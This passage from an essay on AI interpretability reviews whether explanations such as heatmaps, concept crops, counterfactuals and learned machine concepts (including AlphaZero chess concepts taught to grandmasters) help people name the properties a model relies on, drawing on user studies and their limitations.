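- Check whether very different methods find the same feature.
- Change the feature and see whether anything in the world changes with it.

Buckner illustrates the last of these with his memory of a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably brought on a visual migraine. The jagged pattern he saw predicted the forest perfectly, but removing it with medicine would not have changed the trees.

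Evidence on whether non-robust features are real is mixed. Networks of different designs learn the same ones, which suggests they are real, but Li and colleagues found that they were much less useful for other kinds of training. An artefact can still explain a model's decision as well as a real feature can. If a classifier labels a photograph "sunset" because of a lens flare, the flare explains the label even though it was not in the sky.

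Buckner also denies that an explanation has to be easy to grasp. It can be precise, accurate and consistent with other knowledge, and support successful interventions, even if nobody finds it intuitive. That may be enough for a scientist who wants to control how a protein folds, but a person who wants to know why a model rejected their application still needs an explanation they can understand.

### Teaching grandmasters new chess concepts

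People can sometimes learn a machine's unfamiliar concepts. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and plays better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts behind its plans by comparing the sequence of moves it preferred with worse sequences it had considered. They searched for a direction v among its internal activations that satisfied

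v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ are the activations for the preferred sequence and z⁻ₜ those for a worse one. A concept that AlphaZero was trying to avoid would reverse the inequality.

The researchers kept one of these directions only if training an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of its concept helped that version choose the same moves as the final version in new positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the directions. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did.

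Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or definition for any concept. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44.

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, planning to retreat the bishop afterwards. A grandmaster moved the bishop straight to its final square and missed the chance to weaken the opponent's pawns. This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles at first, but two of four after studying the solutions. With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying the solutions but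 missed AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards.

The results are encouraging but far from conclusive. Each score came from only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the four players gained just five, three, two and one correct answers. The new puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group studied unrelated positions. Players may also have chosen AlphaZero's moves for reasons different from AlphaZero's.

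### A familiar word or a new one?

If a property has no exact name, one option is to describe it with the nearest familiar word and state how often that description is wrong. Suppose a classifier accepts shapes with hues from 0 to 40 degrees, and people call the first half of that range red and the second half orange. On a test with one shape for each of the 360 degrees, "it accepts red shapes" correctly predicts 340 outputs, or 94 per cent. But it misses half of the shapes the classifier accepts, so reporting only the overall error rate would be misleading. Here, "it accepts red or orange shapes" would predict every output correctly without a new word.

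Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing words instead. They accept that a long enough description in ordinary language might capture any concept, but think it would often be too cumbersome to use. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to come up with "houseboat". A familiar word can also hide differences between a network's concept and ours. When researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive, the name suggested that the two concepts of sentiment matched. Hewitt and colleagues would label it "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that they probably don't match.

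They also added new words to a language model's vocabulary without changing the rest of the model. One word controlled the length of the model's responses, and another stood for the model's own standard of a good response. These experiments show that a new word can help people control a model, but not that people can learn what the word stands for in the model. Evidence that people can learn this comes mainly from studies like the one with grandmasters.

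For most people who receive a single decision, a familiar word with a statement of its errors seems better, because they have little reason to study dozens of examples to learn a new concept. Learning one is more worthwhile for specialists who work with the same model every day, especially if the concept could improve their own work.

Neither option works well for non-robust features. If an invisible pattern makes a network classify a picture of a dog as a cat, the nearest familiar word for the pattern might be "cat-like", but people would see only a dog. Hewitt and colleagues themselves doubt that people will be able to reason about adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues propose changing the models by building human preferences into their training. When they trained networks on pictures that kept mainly robust features, the networks became much harder to fool, although Li and colleagues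 found only limited resistance against stronger attacks.

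## Do explanations help people name the right property?

An accurate explanation is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers have been testing what people conclude from explanations since well before 2025, but few experiments asked people to name a property. Many instead asked people to predict a model's outputs, assuming that anyone who can do this understands what the model relies on. Most of the evidence about heatmaps dates from 2020 to 2023, while studies from 2025 and 2026 have mainly added results about concepts and written explanations.

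Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online. Each participant studied five pictures along with a classifier's outputs for them, then predicted its outputs for seven new pictures, and did this three times. Some participants also received heatmaps for the pictures they studied. Nobody had heatmaps during the tests, because a heatmap can give away the output. The researchers then calculated

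utility = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

In the first task, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the background of the picture. Averaged over the three tests, people without heatmaps correctly predicted 62 per cent of its outputs and people with Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 82 per cent, a utility of 1.34. A control group saw heatmaps that marked whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of the classifier. These heatmaps had a utility of 0.95, so Grad-CAM's benefit came from more than giving people something extra to look at.

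The second task involved leaves from two plant families that people couldn't tell apart by shape. All six heatmap methods had a utility between 1.05 and 1.13. In the third task, an ImageNet classifier had to distinguish red foxes from kit foxes, and half of the pictures were ones it had mislabelled. The methods' utility ranged from 0.90 to 1.00, and none did better than giving people no explanation.

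Utility can be high even when people haven't identified the right property. For example, people could predict most of the first classifier's outputs without knowing whether it relied on the snow's brightness or its texture.

### Would it help to show people what to look for?

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed with the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. To support this, they used a program that approximates human judgements of similarity to measure how similar the highlighted parts of the two categories looked. The more similar the parts were, the less the heatmaps helped. The highlighted parts of the two kinds of fox were very similar whichever method produced the heatmaps.

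The correlation fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because it comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. For example, one simple rule explained most of what the wolf-and-husky classifier did, while the fox classifier's mistakes may have had many causes, leaving no single rule for people to learn. A better test would keep the task the same and add the missing information.

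*CRAFT* (2022) came close to doing this. It used the same three tasks, but its explanations included small crops from pictures that produced similar activity inside the network. Each group of crops represented a concept, and heatmaps showed where that concept appeared. Utility rose to 1.53 for wolves and huskies, but was only 0.87 for foxes. The fox result counts against the hypothesis, though not decisively, because the crops may not have supplied the missing information. People who see a row of fox ears must still work out whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour.

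*CRAFT* also tested whether people could see what the crops had in common, by asking them to find the odd one out among five crops. Machine-learning experts were right 70 per cent of the time and other people 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The crops therefore usually shared something visible, but people could pass this test without being able to name it.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, repeated the prediction experiment with 465 people, replacing the leaves with otters and beavers. Their own method blurs parts of a picture until a feature inside the network switches off, then highlights those parts. The table compares the utility scores:

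| Study | Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves, or otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| *CRAFT* | CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Geng and colleagues | CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Geng and colleagues | VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

CRAFT had the highest score for wolves and huskies in its developers' experiment, but in the later one people did worse with it than without it. Different pictures and participants may explain some of the change. The fox task had also become much easier, which left less room for improvement. People without explanations predicted about 86 per cent of the outputs, compared with 60 per cent in the original study. Concept explanations can help people detect a simple bias, but estimates of how much they help vary too widely to rely on any one study's figure.

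### A black border

Achtibat and colleagues asked people a more direct question, whether a thick black border around a picture had affected a classifier's output. They trained one classifier that used the border and another that did not, then produced explanations of both classifiers' outputs on pictures with the border. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

People shown concept relevance propagation, which pairs heatmaps for individual channels with example pictures, recognised the border's influence 89.1 per cent of the time. When the border had no influence, they correctly said so 72.6 per cent of the time. The figures were 74.9 and 52.6 per cent for Grad-CAM, and 53.7 and 49.7 per cent for Integrated Gradients. Guessing would give 50 per cent on both measures.

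The people who saw Integrated Gradients were nevertheless the most confident in their answers. They also gave their heatmaps one of the two highest ratings for clarity, while concept relevance propagation got the lowest. How clear people find an explanation is therefore a poor measure of whether it has informed them.

Even the best explanations in this experiment would cause many false alarms if few models relied on the border. If 100 of 1,000 models did, people using concept relevance propagation would correctly identify about 89 of them but also wrongly suspect about 247 of the other 900. Only 27 per cent of their suspicions would be right, compared with 15 per cent for people using Grad-CAM.

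The experiment only partly tests whether people can recognise a property. A border has a fixed location, so an ordinary heatmap can show its influence by highlighting the edge of the picture. The participants didn't have to work out whether the classifier responded to the border's blackness, its thickness or its straight edges. They also knew in advance that the question was about the border, which they might not have thought of themselves.

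### What heatmaps lead people to notice

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), 64 people with technical backgrounds predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in new pictures. Those who had studied heatmaps of similar pictures were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who hadn't.

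The participants also listed the features they thought the network responded to. Features with a location on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or a saddle, made up 83.9 per cent of those listed by people who had seen heatmaps and 54.6 per cent of those listed by people who hadn't. For horses, people without heatmaps mentioned colour and background more often. Heatmaps may therefore make people less likely to consider properties that are hard to highlight. But nobody had established what the network relied on, so the study can't show which group's lists were more accurate.

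More recent work on heatmaps is no more encouraging. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), Kares, Speith and colleagues gave 166 technology graduates heatmaps made by Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. The participants estimated a classifier's accuracy for a category, then judged which of six more pictures it would label correctly. Their estimates were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with guided backpropagation and 21 with LIME. Even with Grad-CAM, 37 per cent of their judgements about individual pictures were wrong. Because every participant saw heatmaps, the study compares the three methods but doesn't show whether any of them helped.

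It also found that automated tests are a poor substitute for experiments with people. Guided backpropagation did best on four of seven common measures of heatmap quality, but Grad-CAM was more useful to the participants. Colin and colleagues had also found that a standard measure of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would help people.

### Animals with known properties

The most direct evidence about naming properties comes from Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, built from blocks, and trained a network to tell them apart. The main difference was the position of the legs. Stretchies also tended to have rounder blocks and, when the legs were ambiguous, to be redder. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the category.

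The researchers controlled how the pictures were made, so they could change one property at a time and measure the network's response. The network's answer changed in 41.7 per cent of cases when they moved the legs, 7.1 per cent when they changed the colour and 3.9 per cent when they changed the blocks' shape.

They then assigned 240 people to one of three kinds of explanation. The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how certain the network was that each showed a Peeky or a Stretchy. The second showed counterfactuals, pictures that changed gradually in whatever way would alter the network's output. The third showed concepts that a program had found inside the network, with the matching regions highlighted in example pictures. The participants then judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the network. This table gives the percentage of correct answers from the 192 people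 whose responses the researchers kept:

| Property | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs (relevant) | 86 | 100 | 46 |
| Colour (relevant) | 59 | 82 | 32 |
| Shape of the blocks (relevant) | 93 | 90 | 32 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 96 | 79 | 19 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70 | 71 | 32 |
| Overall | 81 | 85 | 32 |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted pictures was not statistically significant, but counterfactuals helped people recognise the role of colour, which many people who saw sorted pictures missed. Some participants expected a relevant property to separate the two animals perfectly. One argued that colour couldn't matter because there were blue Peekies as well as blue Stretchies.

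But counterfactuals made people more likely to misjudge the background, because the edits also altered it slightly. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. Counterfactuals are the most promising way to help people distinguish properties in the same region of a picture, but even a slight unintended change can mislead them.

Participants shown concept explanations did worse than guessing. Like ordinary heatmaps, these explanations highlighted regions without showing which property of the region mattered. One participant noted that when the animal was highlighted, "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the network's output, so better concepts might have been more useful.

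The relevant and irrelevant properties were less distinct than the table suggests. Bending the animal's body changed the network's answer in 3.6 per cent of cases, almost as often as changing the blocks' shape did. The researchers counted only shape as relevant because changing it shifted the output in a consistent direction, while the effects of bending were essentially random. Both are causes by Woodward's definition, so the participants who called posture relevant were right in that sense.

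### Noticing a property and judging it

People may also see that a model relies on a property without realising that it shouldn't. In Müller and Klausing's *When more precision is worse* (2026), 59 people rated a simulated AI that judged whether someone near a railway line was in danger. Each decision came with five other pictures showing what the AI treated as similar. If the AI relied on a property, such as the person's distance from the track, all five pictures shared that property with the original. Otherwise the property varied.

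People gave an AI that relied on distance an average rating of 60.1 out of 100, compared with 48.5 for one that ignored it, which makes sense because distance matters to safety. The background didn't matter, so they should have given a lower rating to an AI that relied on it. But the average ratings were 55.0 with the same background throughout and 53.6 with varied backgrounds, which was not a significant difference. Only five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, although an instruction video had warned everyone that overly similar pictures could mean the AI would fail elsewhere.

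When the pictures varied in distance, people even gave higher ratings to an AI that kept the background the same. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have been rating how relevant the visible properties were to danger rather than how well the AI worked. The study didn't include a question about whether people had noticed the repeated background, so it can't show whether they overlooked it or saw it and didn't mind.

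An earlier study, Müller's *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), found a similar problem. People preferred explanations that closely matched the original picture, and didn't distinguish useful generalisations from mistakes. For a picture of someone walking on the tracks, they gave equally low ratings to example pictures that showed various activities on the tracks and to examples that all showed the same wrong activity.

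### Explanations in words

An explanation in words can name a property directly, which should make the task easier. *DEXTER* (2025) generates pictures that a classifier strongly assigns to a category, captions them, and has a language model write a report on the classifier's likely biases. It was tested on classifiers that sorted faces into two age groups, some of them trained on data in which age and gender were correlated. The researchers told people recruited online about the biases in the training data, then asked them to rate the reports for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. The average rating was 4.0 out of 5. This shows that people found the reports consistent with what they already knew, but it doesn't show whether they could have discovered the biases by reading them.

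*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) asked 35 people to choose, from four options, which property of a bird an edit had changed, such as the colour of its beak. They were right 53 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM heatmaps, 76.5 per cent with edited pictures from an older method and 88.4 per cent with the paper's own method. But with the paper's method, people also saw a vision-language model's name for the edited property, so they could have just picked the option that matched it. The question also covered only what had changed in the picture, not whether the classifier relied on that property.

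Mayne and colleagues found that language models' explanations of their own answers improved predictions, but other models made those predictions, not people. Evidence about specialists is also limited. The two dermatologists who helped audit skin-cancer classifiers could describe many differences between edited pictures, but the audit did not compare them with specialists who had only ordinary photographs and the classifiers' outputs. In the experiment with imaginary animals, participants did about as well with sorted pictures as with counterfactuals. Written explanations should therefore also have to outperform sorted pictures, in tests with readers who don't already know the answer.
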